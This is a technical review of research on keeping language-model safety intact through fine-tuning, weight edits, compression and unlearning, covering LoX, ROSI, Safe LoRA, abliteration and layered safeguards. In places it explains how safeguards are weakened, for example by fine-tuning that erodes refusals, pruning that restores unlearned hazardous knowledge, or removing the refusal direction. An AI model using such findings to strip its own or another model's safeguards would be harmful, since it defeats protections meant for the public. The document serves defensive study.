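If later training will undo part of what alignment did, a developer can exaggerate the alignment first. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, do this with low-rank extrapolation. For each weight matrix, they compute the change that alignment made, $\Delta W_{\text{align}} = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$, and use singular value decomposition to find its $k$ leading output directions, the columns of $U_k$. The edit enlarges the change along those directions:

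$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W_{\text{align}} + \alpha\, U_k U_k^\top \Delta W_{\text{align}}$$

LoX chooses $k$ by adding only the leading parts of the alignment change to the base model and keeping the smallest number of parts that brings the attack success rate within one percentage point of the aligned model's. For the main model, this gave $k = 6$. With $\alpha = 1.25$, the edit multiplies those six parts by 2.25 and leaves the rest alone. Suppose alignment moved one column of a matrix by $(4, 1)$ and the first axis is the leading direction. LoX turns this into $(9, 1)$. If fine-tuning then subtracts 3 from the first coordinate, 6 remains, compared with 1 without the edit.

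Perin and colleagues aligned the Llama 2 7B base model themselves instead of using Meta's chat model. They used DPO on 65,600 examples about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then fine-tuned the aligned model with and without the edit and measured attack success on 100 harmful requests. For comparison, they fine-tuned the unedited model on data that included 2.5% safety examples.

| Fine-tuning data | No edit | LoX | Safety examples mixed in |
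|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| Dolly (instructions) | 52% | 7% | 0% |

The model could still learn after the LoX edit. Accuracy on GSM8K was 36.5% with LoX and 37.1% without it, and the helpfulness score after training on Dolly was slightly higher with LoX, at 2.23 compared with 2.07. Mixing safety examples into the training data protected the model at least as well as LoX, but helpfulness on Dolly was lower, at 1.94.

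All the aligned models had an attack success rate of zero before fine-tuning, so a test at that point could not have shown any benefit from LoX.

LoX worked less well in several other settings:

- **Less alignment data.** For a Llama 2 model aligned on 22,500 examples, LoX lowered attack success after GSM8K training from 47% to 13%, but after Alpaca training only from 69% to 56%.
- **A different model.** On two aligned versions of Mistral 7B, attack success after Alpaca training fell only from 80% to 77% and from 69% to 66%. A difference of three answers in 100 could easily be chance.
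- **Faster training.** At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ on GSM8K, the edited model was no safer than the unedited one after the first and sixth passes through the data, and less safe after the second.
- **Too strong an edit.** One Mistral model produced nonsense at $\alpha = 1.25$, so the researchers reduced $\alpha$ to 0.5. Enlarging the whole alignment change instead of its leading part made outputs break down at lower strengths.

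Perin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning damages safety by counteracting the leading directions of the alignment change. Their evidence is that these directions make up a smaller share of the total weight change after fine-tuning. But that share can fall even if fine-tuning doesn't change the weights along those directions. If alignment changed a column by $(4, 1)$ and fine-tuning adds $(0, 3)$, the total becomes $(4, 4)$. The first coordinate is still 4, but its share of the length drops from 97% to 71%. Their edit, LoX, also raises this share by construction, so a higher share after the edit doesn't explain why the model is safer.

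Plots of attack success around each model showed that LoX had moved the model from a narrow safe valley to a wider, flatter safe region. The reason may simply be that the edit moves the model further from the point where it starts to comply. Attack success can't fall below zero, so the plot will look flat around any model well inside the safe region.

### ROSI before and after fine-tuning

Abu Shairah and colleagues tested applying ROSI before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly for 3,000 steps and measured refusal on 550 harmful requests. They also tried Safe LoRA, which filters a LoRA update to preserve alignment.

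| Steps, in order | Refusal rate | Requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 99.8% | 1 |
| LoRA | 82.7% | 95 |
| LoRA, then ROSI | 85.5% | 80 |
| ROSI, then LoRA | 98.6% | 8 |
| Safe LoRA | 95.5% | 25 |
| Safe LoRA, then ROSI | 98.9% | 6 |
| ROSI, then Safe LoRA | 100.0% | 0 |

As with LoX, ROSI showed almost no benefit before fine-tuning, when it made this model refuse just one more request. After LoRA training, the model edited with ROSI beforehand refused 87 more requests than the unedited model.

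The difference between the two orders is larger than the formula alone would suggest. Let $\Delta$ be the LoRA update and $\bar{\Delta}$ the average of its rows. If the direction $\hat{s}$, the strength $\alpha$ and the update stay the same, the two orders give

$$\text{LoRA first:}\quad W + \Delta + \alpha\,\hat{s}\,(\bar{w} + \bar{\Delta})^\top \qquad\qquad \text{ROSI first:}\quad W + \Delta + \alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^\top$$

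The two models differ only by $\alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{\Delta}^\top$, so they should be nearly identical unless the LoRA update has an unusually large average row. Yet their refusal rates differ by 13 points, probably because $\Delta$ or the measured direction $\hat{s}$ also depends on the order of editing and fine-tuning.

Abu Shairah and colleagues favour the explanation that ROSI moves the model to a region where training disturbs safety less. They add that a rank-one update may be too simple to restore safety once fine-tuning has disrupted it. To separate these explanations, researchers could save $\hat{s}$ and $\bar{w}$ from the original model and apply them after fine-tuning. If refusal then recovered to about 98%, the problem would be the direction measured after fine-tuning.

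Repair may still work despite the weak result for LoRA followed by ROSI, since RESTA recovered much more safety on the same model and questions after other fine-tunes. The LoRA and ROSI experiment covers only one model and one harmless dataset, and it doesn't measure performance on the fine-tuning task or test for over-refusal.

### A theory of how alignment decays

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula for how supervised fine-tuning changes the probability $S$ of an aligned answer. It takes a simple form if we look at one token, assume that aligned and unaligned answers begin with different tokens, and ignore similarities between tokens and prompts:

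$$\Delta S \approx \eta\, S(1-S)\Big[(q^+ - q^-)^\top p \;-\; S \sum_i (q_i^+)^2 \;+\; (1-S)\sum_i (q_i^-)^2\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p$ is the distribution of next tokens in the training data. The model's next-token distribution is $q^+$ when the answer will be aligned and $q^-$ when it won't. The term with $p$ is the driving force, which raises $S$ if the training data resembles aligned answers. The other two terms form the rebound force, which pulls a strongly aligned model back.

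The rebound is strongest when every refusal begins with the same token. For a model that refuses 95% of the time and whose harmful answers begin with ten equally likely tokens, the rebound force is then $-0.95 + 0.005 = -0.945$. If refusals begin with four equally likely tokens instead, the force is only about $-0.23$.

Experiments on base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B agreed with this prediction. Huang and colleagues trained the models to be safe using answers with different amounts of variety, then fine-tuned them on Alpaca. Models that had learned more uniform refusals lost their safety faster, even when compared at equal levels of safety. The researchers could not measure the forces themselves, and their experiments used training rather than weight edits.

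The theory can still make predictions for an edited model, because its formula depends on the model's state at the start of fine-tuning. Dividing $\Delta S$ by $S(1-S)$ gives the change in log-odds, which equals the learning rate times the total force. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the log-odds of refusal by 0.01 per step. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests would take about 294 steps to fall to 50%, and one that refuses 99.9% would take about 691. A test of 100 prompts would not detect an increase from 99.9% to 99.99%, but that increase would delay the fall by another 230 steps. This could explain why LoX and ROSI showed a large benefit after fine-tuning despite showing very little before it.

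The prediction about uniform refusals remains untested for these edits. LoX and ROSI both strengthen a few directions, which might make refusals more alike and increase the rebound, but neither study measured how varied the refusals were. A factual edit has only one correct answer, so the theory would predict a strong rebound. Cheng and colleagues found decay consistent with this, although shifted inputs could also explain it.

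Evidence is mixed on whether more alignment training helps safety survive fine-tuning. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned safe models on unsafe answers, safety quickly returned to its starting level however long the safety training had lasted. In the LoX experiments, where the fine-tuning data was harmless, increasing the alignment data from 22,500 to 65,600 examples cut the attack success rate for Llama 2 after Alpaca training from 69% to 32%. For Mistral, the same increase cut the rate from 80% to 69% after Alpaca training but raised it from 12% to 22% after GSM8K training. The theory also assumes small steps and limited data, so it does little to explain why LoX failed at a high learning rate.

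Huang and colleagues found that models relearned safe behaviour faster if their original safety training had been longer, even after later fine-tuning had returned their safety scores to the starting level. Edits might also speed up relearning. Researchers could test this by taking an edited and an unedited model that refuse equally often after fine-tuning, giving both the same short course of safety training, and comparing how quickly they recover.

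### Editing first, constraining training or repairing afterwards

Safe LoRA is often described as a safer way to fine-tune, but it acts only after LoRA training has finished. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, subtract an unaligned model's weights from an aligned model's to get a matrix $V$ for each layer, usually from the base and chat versions of one model. They then filter the LoRA update:

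$$\Delta W' = C\,\Delta W, \qquad C = \frac{V V^\top}{\lVert V \rVert_F}$$

The method replaces $\Delta W$ with $\Delta W'$ only in layers where the cosine similarity between $\Delta W$ and $\Delta W'$ is below a threshold. It replaced about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The threshold may need adjusting for each model. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which applies the method to four model families, tries thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0.

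Hsu and colleagues describe $C$ as a fast approximation to a projection, but it also shrinks the update. If $V$ has singular values of 0.3 and 0.4, then $\lVert V \rVert_F = 0.5$, and $C$ keeps 18% of the update along one direction and 32% along the other. An exact projection would keep all of the update along both directions, and if $V$ is square and invertible, it would leave the whole update unchanged. Part of Safe LoRA's benefit may therefore come from weakening the fine-tune in the chosen layers. Researchers could check this by just scaling the update down by the same amount.

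Other methods act during training. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) treats fine-tuning as constrained optimisation, in which the model must improve at its task while preserving its behaviour on harmful prompts. Preventative steering comes from research on persona vectors, which are activation directions for character traits. It adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the activations while the model trains. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model then doesn't have to shift as far in that direction to fit the data. For example, if the data would normally teach a shift of 5 and steering supplies 4, the weights have to learn only 1, and only that shift remains when the steering stops.

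| Approach | When it acts | What it needs | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoX | Before fine-tuning | Base and aligned checkpoints, and safety tests to choose $k$ | The developer |
| ROSI | Before fine-tuning | About 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts | The developer |
| Safety examples | During fine-tuning | Harmful requests with safe answers | Whoever fine-tunes |
| Preventative steering | During fine-tuning | A vector for the unwanted trait and modified training code | Whoever fine-tunes |
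| Safe LoRA | After LoRA training | Base and chat checkpoints | Whoever fine-tunes |
| RESTA | After fine-tuning | A safety vector from a separate harmful fine-tune | Whoever holds the fine-tuned weights |

These methods differ little in how much computation they need. Safe LoRA needs no training data and computes each filter in about 0.009 seconds on a modern GPU, while LoX and ROSI need no training at all. It matters more whether a method needs the cooperation of whoever fine-tunes the model. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service controls every stage and can combine methods, as Abu Shairah and colleagues did with ROSI and Safe LoRA. A developer that releases open weights can rely only on what it does before release, and everyone who downloads the model also gets any over-refusal the edit causes.

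Results from ordinary fine-tuning are a poor guide to whether a safeguard will survive deliberate attempts to remove it, because an attacker with the weights can keep training the model until the safeguard fails.

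## Measuring several interventions on one model

Developers often edit, fine-tune and compress the same model, and each change can weaken the ones before it. Kolbeinsson and colleagues measured such effects in 417 combinations of knowledge editing, compression and unlearning. Unlearning, which tries to remove hazardous knowledge, was the only safety intervention. The study did not test refusal training or refusal edits. Its method would work for both, although its numbers may not apply to them.

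### Two measures of how interventions combine

The study covers ten methods. Three write new facts into a model: MEMIT, ordinary fine-tuning, and LoRA. Four compress the model: Wanda and SparseGPT set a chosen share of the weights to zero (pruning), while GPTQ and AWQ store each weight in fewer bits (quantization). The other three are unlearning methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to make hazardous text less likely. Gradient difference does the same but also preserves the model's predictions on unrelated text. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disrupts the activations that hazardous topics produce.

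Kolbeinsson and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the base version of Llama-3 8B. They scored edit success by how closely the model's answers matched the new facts. They measured hazardous knowledge with 3,260 four-option questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity from WMDP. The unmodified model scored 58%. Complete unlearning should give about 25%, the score from guessing.

Their two measures compare the scores $s_{AB}$, with intervention $A$ applied first, and $s_{BA}$, with $B$ applied first:

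$$\text{order sensitivity} = |s_{AB} - s_{BA}|, \qquad \text{order-free error} = 1 - \max(s_{AB}, s_{BA})$$

Suppose the two scores are 0.9 and 0.6. The order sensitivity is 0.3, and the order-free error is 0.1, because the better order falls 0.1 short of a perfect score. This calculation follows the paper's description, but the equation in the preprint uses the minimum of the two scores, which would give an error of 0.4. The published results match the description. For example, fine-tuning combined with 4-bit GPTQ had edit success scores of 0.79 and 0.44 in the two orders, and the reported error is 0.21. On WMDP, where lower is better, the reported error is the lower of the two scores, so even perfect unlearning has an error of about 0.25.

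Order-free error can make two interventions look more compatible than they are, because it picks the better order separately for each outcome. Gradient difference and LoRA are an example:

| Order | Edit success | WMDP score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, then LoRA | 100% | 54% |
| LoRA, then gradient difference | 44% | 30% |

In both orders, the later intervention undid much of the earlier one. For example, writing 50 unrelated facts into the model with LoRA after unlearning brought its WMDP score almost back to the original 58%. The reported errors, 0.00 for editing and 0.30 for unlearning, make the two methods appear to combine well because each figure comes from a different order. The order sensitivity scores, 0.56 for editing and 0.24 for unlearning, do show the problem, but reporting every score for each order would show it more directly.

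### What compression does to edits and unlearning

Compression generally weakened edits, and whether it was better to edit or compress first depended on the compression method. The table shows results at 4 bits per weight, down from the original 16.

| Editor | Compression | Edit success, editing first | Edit success, compressing first | MMLU, editing first | MMLU, compressing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
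| Fine-tuning | GPTQ | 79% | 44% | 59% | 58% |
| LoRA | GPTQ | 58% | 21% | 58% | 57% |
| MEMIT | GPTQ | 84% | 81% | 59% | 58% |
| Fine-tuning | AWQ | 95% | 99% | 59% | 57% |
| LoRA | AWQ | 91% | 100% | 59% | 58% |
| MEMIT | AWQ | 93% | 92% | 59% | 58% |

Results were better when editing came before GPTQ compression but after AWQ compression, although with AWQ the order hardly mattered for MEMIT. The gap between the two orders with AWQ was larger at 3 bits for all three editors. LoRA edits, for example, scored 46% when AWQ was applied after editing and 100% when it was applied first.

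MMLU did not reveal these losses, so a developer who checked only general ability after compression would have missed them. In the 3-bit LoRA example, the model scored 51% on MMLU in both orders, even though it lost more than half of its edit success in one of them.

Pruning also lowered edit success less when it was done before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone gave an edit success of 99%. This fell to 64% when SparseGPT then removed 45% of the weights, but fine-tuning a model that SparseGPT had already pruned gave 96%.

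Comparing the two orders does not fully isolate the effect of order, because some models that were compressed first were also compressed again at the end. Most compression methods require the user to decompress a model before changing it, so Kolbeinsson and colleagues recompressed such models after editing or unlearning. In pruned models, the second round may have mostly removed weights that the first had already set to zero, which would help to explain why the edits survived.

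Unlearning was harder on a compressed model. RMU alone lowered the WMDP score to 29%. Applying 4-bit GPTQ afterwards left it at 27%, but applying GPTQ first left it at 45%. The model on which unlearning failed had the higher MMLU score (58% compared with 53%), so choosing between the two by general ability would have favoured the less safe one.

Compressing a model after unlearning can also bring hazardous knowledge back. Unlearning with gradient difference lowered the WMDP score to 26%. Pruning 25% of the weights with Wanda then raised the score to 35%, and pruning 45% raised it to 46%. The original model scored 50% after the same 45% pruning, so most of the benefit of unlearning had disappeared.

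These scores measure knowledge imperfectly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. A model can therefore score well above the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing the subject, and an intervention can change the score by changing how the model guesses.

MEMIT and RMU worked well together in either order, with edit success of at least 96% and WMDP scores of 29% and 30%. The two methods normally edit different layers, but the results hardly changed when Kolbeinsson and colleagues made them edit the same ones. A more likely explanation is that the new facts and the hazardous topics involve different inputs, whereas a refusal edit and safety training both act on harmful requests.

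### Base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3

The study includes a matched comparison of Llama-3 8B and its Instruct version, with Wanda removing 25% of the weights.

| Order | Measure | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, then Wanda | Edit success | 70.1% | 93.9% |
| Wanda, then MEMIT | Edit success | 94.6% | 99.1% |
| RMU, then Wanda | WMDP score | 28.5% | 26.8% |
| Wanda, then RMU | WMDP score | 31.9% | 31.8% |
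| MEMIT, then RMU | Edit success | 95.6% | 93.9% |
| RMU, then MEMIT | Edit success | 96.9% | 89.4% |

Both models did better with pruning before editing and with unlearning before pruning. Kolbeinsson and colleagues conclude that architecture and pretraining affect these combinations more than instruction tuning does. The comparison supports this only for the order effects of a few methods. It does not include scores for each intervention alone on the Instruct model, so it cannot show whether the interactions are equally large in both versions.

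The largest difference between the two models, on MEMIT followed by Wanda, may be a fluke. The base model's edit success was 70% after Wanda removed 25% of the weights, but 85% after it removed 35% and 75% after it removed 45%, and heavier pruning should not preserve more edits. In tests of three interventions, the base model scored between 95% and 99.5% in every order that had Wanda after MEMIT. The choice of facts is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.24 between the two orders, because its reported standard error over ten batches of edits is only 0.03. A problem with that particular configuration might explain it.

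That result also accounts for most of the apparent disagreement with two other tuned models, Mistral 7B Instruct and Yi 1.5 9B Chat. The order sensitivity of MEMIT and Wanda was 0.24 in base Llama, 0.00 in Mistral and 0.01 in Yi. For MEMIT and AWQ, however, it was 0.11 in Mistral and 0.01 in the other two. In both Llama and Mistral, RMU had low order sensitivity with all three methods it was paired with (MEMIT, AWQ and Wanda). The researchers could not find settings that made RMU work on Yi. Mistral and Yi differ from base Llama in family as well as training, so they are weaker evidence about instruction tuning than the two versions of Llama.

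Combining MEMIT, Wanda and RMU did not cause general ability to collapse in either Llama model. Across the six possible orders, MMLU ranged from 53.9% to 56.4% for the base model and from 53.8% to 59.1% for the Instruct model. Edit success varied more, from 93.0% to 99.5% in the base model and from 74.8% to 99.1% in the Instruct model. In both models, the two orders that began with RMU had the lowest edit success.

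Kolbeinsson and colleagues advise compressing early, unlearning next and editing last, but their results with three interventions give this advice little support. The base model had its highest edit success when editing came first. The Instruct model's edit success was 99.1% with editing in the middle, but only about 86% in the two orders with editing last. Pruning first also gave the weakest unlearning in both models. These results are a reason to test the planned sequence on the actual model rather than rely on a general rule.

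### Combining safety measures

O'Brien and colleagues combined data filtering with circuit breaking to reduce the risk from biological threats. They first filtered out documents related to these threats, and their strongest filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main training set. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Finally, they applied circuit breaking, which trains LoRA adapters so that hazardous text produces activations perpendicular to the original ones, while harmless text produces nearly the same activations as before. All the models were base models without formal instruction tuning.

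Filtering and circuit breaking protected against different problems:

| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions about hazardous biology | Protects | Protects | Protects |
| Relevant information supplied in the prompt | Fails | Protects | Protects |
| Long fine-tuning on hazardous text | Protects | Fails | Protects |
| Fine-tuning and supplied information together | Fails | Fails | Fails |

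A filtered model never learned the hazardous information, so further training cannot quickly restore it. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous text, but they could still use a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking made it hard for the model to use such a passage, but fine-tuning even on ordinary Wikipedia text soon removed this protection. Combining filtering with circuit breaking made the models more resistant to several other attacks and gave similar results elsewhere. The last row shows why researchers should also test combined threats.

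A third measure, adding documents containing deliberately false biology to the final stage of pretraining, did not help. O'Brien and colleagues expected the documents to make the hazardous facts harder to learn, but the documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous-knowledge tests. The researchers suspect the documents made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess. They also think the separately written documents may have been too inconsistent to teach a coherent false belief.

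Combining several kinds of pretraining data may help safety survive an edit that removes refusal. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) tested models after removing their refusal direction. Models trained with a combination of filtered data, rephrased text, refusals and tags marking unsafe content were more robust than those trained only with rephrased text or only with refusals, which lost their safety easily. The combination may spread safe behaviour across more of the model's activations, so removing one direction leaves more of that behaviour intact.

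A model's safety also depends on when safety data enters pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied this timing and tested the models as base models, after instruction tuning and after harmless fine-tuning. In ordinary use, models were safest when the data was introduced midway through pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that safety data in pretraining complements later safety training and has only a marginal effect on general ability.

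Measures aimed at different risks can conflict. *Defenses at Odds* (2026) tested six defences for safety, privacy and fairness on six models, in 144 ordered combinations. The results varied with the pair of defences, their order and the model. In some cases, the second defence reduced the risk it targeted but weakened the protection from the first. To find out why, the researchers changed the models' activations in 11 selected cases. In some conflicts, the second defence had counteracted the activation changes that the first depended on. This is direct evidence for one way interventions can interfere, but 11 selected cases cannot show how common it is.

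The 144 combinations amount to 24 per model, but six defences have 30 possible ordered pairs. A total of 24 would fit a design that has two defences for each risk and never pairs defences for the same risk. If so, the study would provide little evidence about what happens when a developer applies two safety interventions to the same model.

Changing the order of training does not always resolve a conflict. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) applied preference training for safety and for helpfulness, in both orders and together, to models that carry out tasks with tools. Safety gains survived later helpfulness training, unlike in many earlier results on chat models. But no training order taught the models strategies that were both safe and helpful, although the training data contained such strategies. Measuring only safety would have made the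 combination look successful.

### Why safeguards need to fail on different inputs

Two safeguards protect more than one only if the second stops some of the requests that get past the first. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of harmful requests that get past each safeguard, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their failures. If both safeguards examine the same requests, the share that gets past both is

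$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are unrelated, 1% of harmful requests get past both. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, the share is 5.5%. If they always miss the same requests, the share is 10%, and the second safeguard adds nothing.

Overlap has the opposite effect on false refusals. If each of two safeguards blocks 5% of harmless requests and their mistakes are independent, together they block 9.75%. If they make the same mistakes, they block only 5%. The best pair would therefore miss different harmful requests but wrongly block the same harmless ones.

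In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested whether seven safeguards fail on the same requests. The safeguards, which include a classifier that checks requests and answers, surround the model instead of editing its weights. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each one separately and recorded which of 100 harmful requests eventually succeeded. The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, but no pair was clearly more correlated than two repeats of the same attack on the undefended model, which had a correlation of 0.62. Adjusting for how easy each request is to get answered removed 71% of the association among pairs that did not include the classifier. Much of the overlap therefore seems to come from the requests, and the experiment could not establish that any pair of safeguards was especially diverse.

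On Vicuna-7B, an older and weakly aligned model, most of the protection came from the classifier. It lowered the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. A second kind of attack still succeeded 19% of the time with the classifier in place, so a safeguard's strength on one test is a poor guide to its strength on another. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, attacks succeeded too rarely to estimate precisely how much the safeguards' effects overlapped.

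Testing the safeguards one at a time also gave a misleading picture of the whole system. The prediction from combining the separate results was that the full system would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but it refused 83%. The separate results also underestimated how many attacks would succeed, wherever the data was precise enough to tell. One reason is that the safeguards run in sequence, so one that rewrites a prompt changes what the next one receives.

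Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether an attacker can get the same harmful subjects past each safeguard by adapting to each one separately. The second, which the formula addresses, is whether the same exact prompt gets past both. The third is how often attacks succeed against the complete system. Answering one question doesn't answer the others, so developers need to test the complete system however much they know about its parts.

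This applies even more to weight edits. Separate safeguards can each block a request, but a model with two edits gives only one answer. It may comply with a request that it would have refused after either edit alone. Chu and colleagues saw this when they strengthened neurons as well as attention heads in Llama-3-8B. The formula for overlapping failures cannot predict such a result. Comparing the failures of two separately edited models can suggest which edits to combine, but researchers still have to build and test the combined model.

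### A minimal test of training and editing

A basic test needs five models: the original, one with only the training, one with only the edit, and one for each order of the two. The ROSI experiments by Abu Shairah and colleagues include all five for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with LoRA training on the Dolly instructions:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Ordinary requests answered | Borderline harmless requests answered |
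|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 99.8% | 98.8% | Not measured |
| LoRA only | 82.7% | Not measured | Not measured |
| ROSI only | 100.0% | 99.8% | Not measured |
| LoRA, then ROSI | 85.5% | Not measured | Not measured |
| ROSI, then LoRA | 98.6% | Not measured | Not measured |

The refusal column is enough to calculate the interaction for each order. It is $98.6 - 100.0 - 82.7 + 99.8 = 15.7$ points with ROSI first and 2.6 points with LoRA first. Both are positive, but much of the first is a ceiling effect, because ROSI alone had almost no room to raise the refusal rate. Using log-odds would not help much, since they are infinite at a rate of 100%. A harder set of harmful requests would avoid this problem.

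The measurements missing from the table matter as much as the scores in it. The model edited before fine-tuning may still refuse harmful requests because it refuses harmless ones too, or because it learned less from the fine-tuning. Each of the five models therefore needs at least three measurements: compliance with harmful requests, refusal of borderline harmless ones, and capability, including performance on the task the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Developers may also need to measure other risks. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) examines how defending a model against one risk can change its exposure to others across safety, fairness and privacy.

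Testing whether the order of editing and training matters takes only two training runs, one from the original model and one from the edited model. Researchers can then apply the edit to the model produced by the first run. Both runs should use the same data in the same sequence, the same settings and the same number of steps. Repeating them with several random seeds would show how much of the difference between orders is ordinary variation in training.

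The edit also needs to be the same in both orders. If the method calculates a direction from the model's activations, researchers should test both an edit recalculated after training, which a developer would normally use, and one saved from the original model.

Glass and colleagues removed the refusal direction completely from Llama models but only partially from Qwen and SOLAR models, where the strength of removal varied by layer. This is reasonable when the aim is an effective edit for each model, but it makes differences between the model families harder to interpret. To test whether instruction tuning affects the result, researchers could run all five conditions on a base model and its aligned version with one fixed procedure, which would take four training runs per seed.

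Researchers should choose each intervention's strength on a separate set of prompts before comparing the results. They should also include a stronger version of each intervention, tested on its own. If doubling the strength of the edit works as well as adding safety training, the developer may not need the training. Likewise, adding more refusals to the training data could make the edit unnecessary.

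A developer who plans to release a quantized model should quantize all five models before taking the final measurements. The GPTQ results show that two models with almost the same MMLU score can differ greatly in how much of an earlier change they retain, and quantization could remove a refusal edit in the same way.
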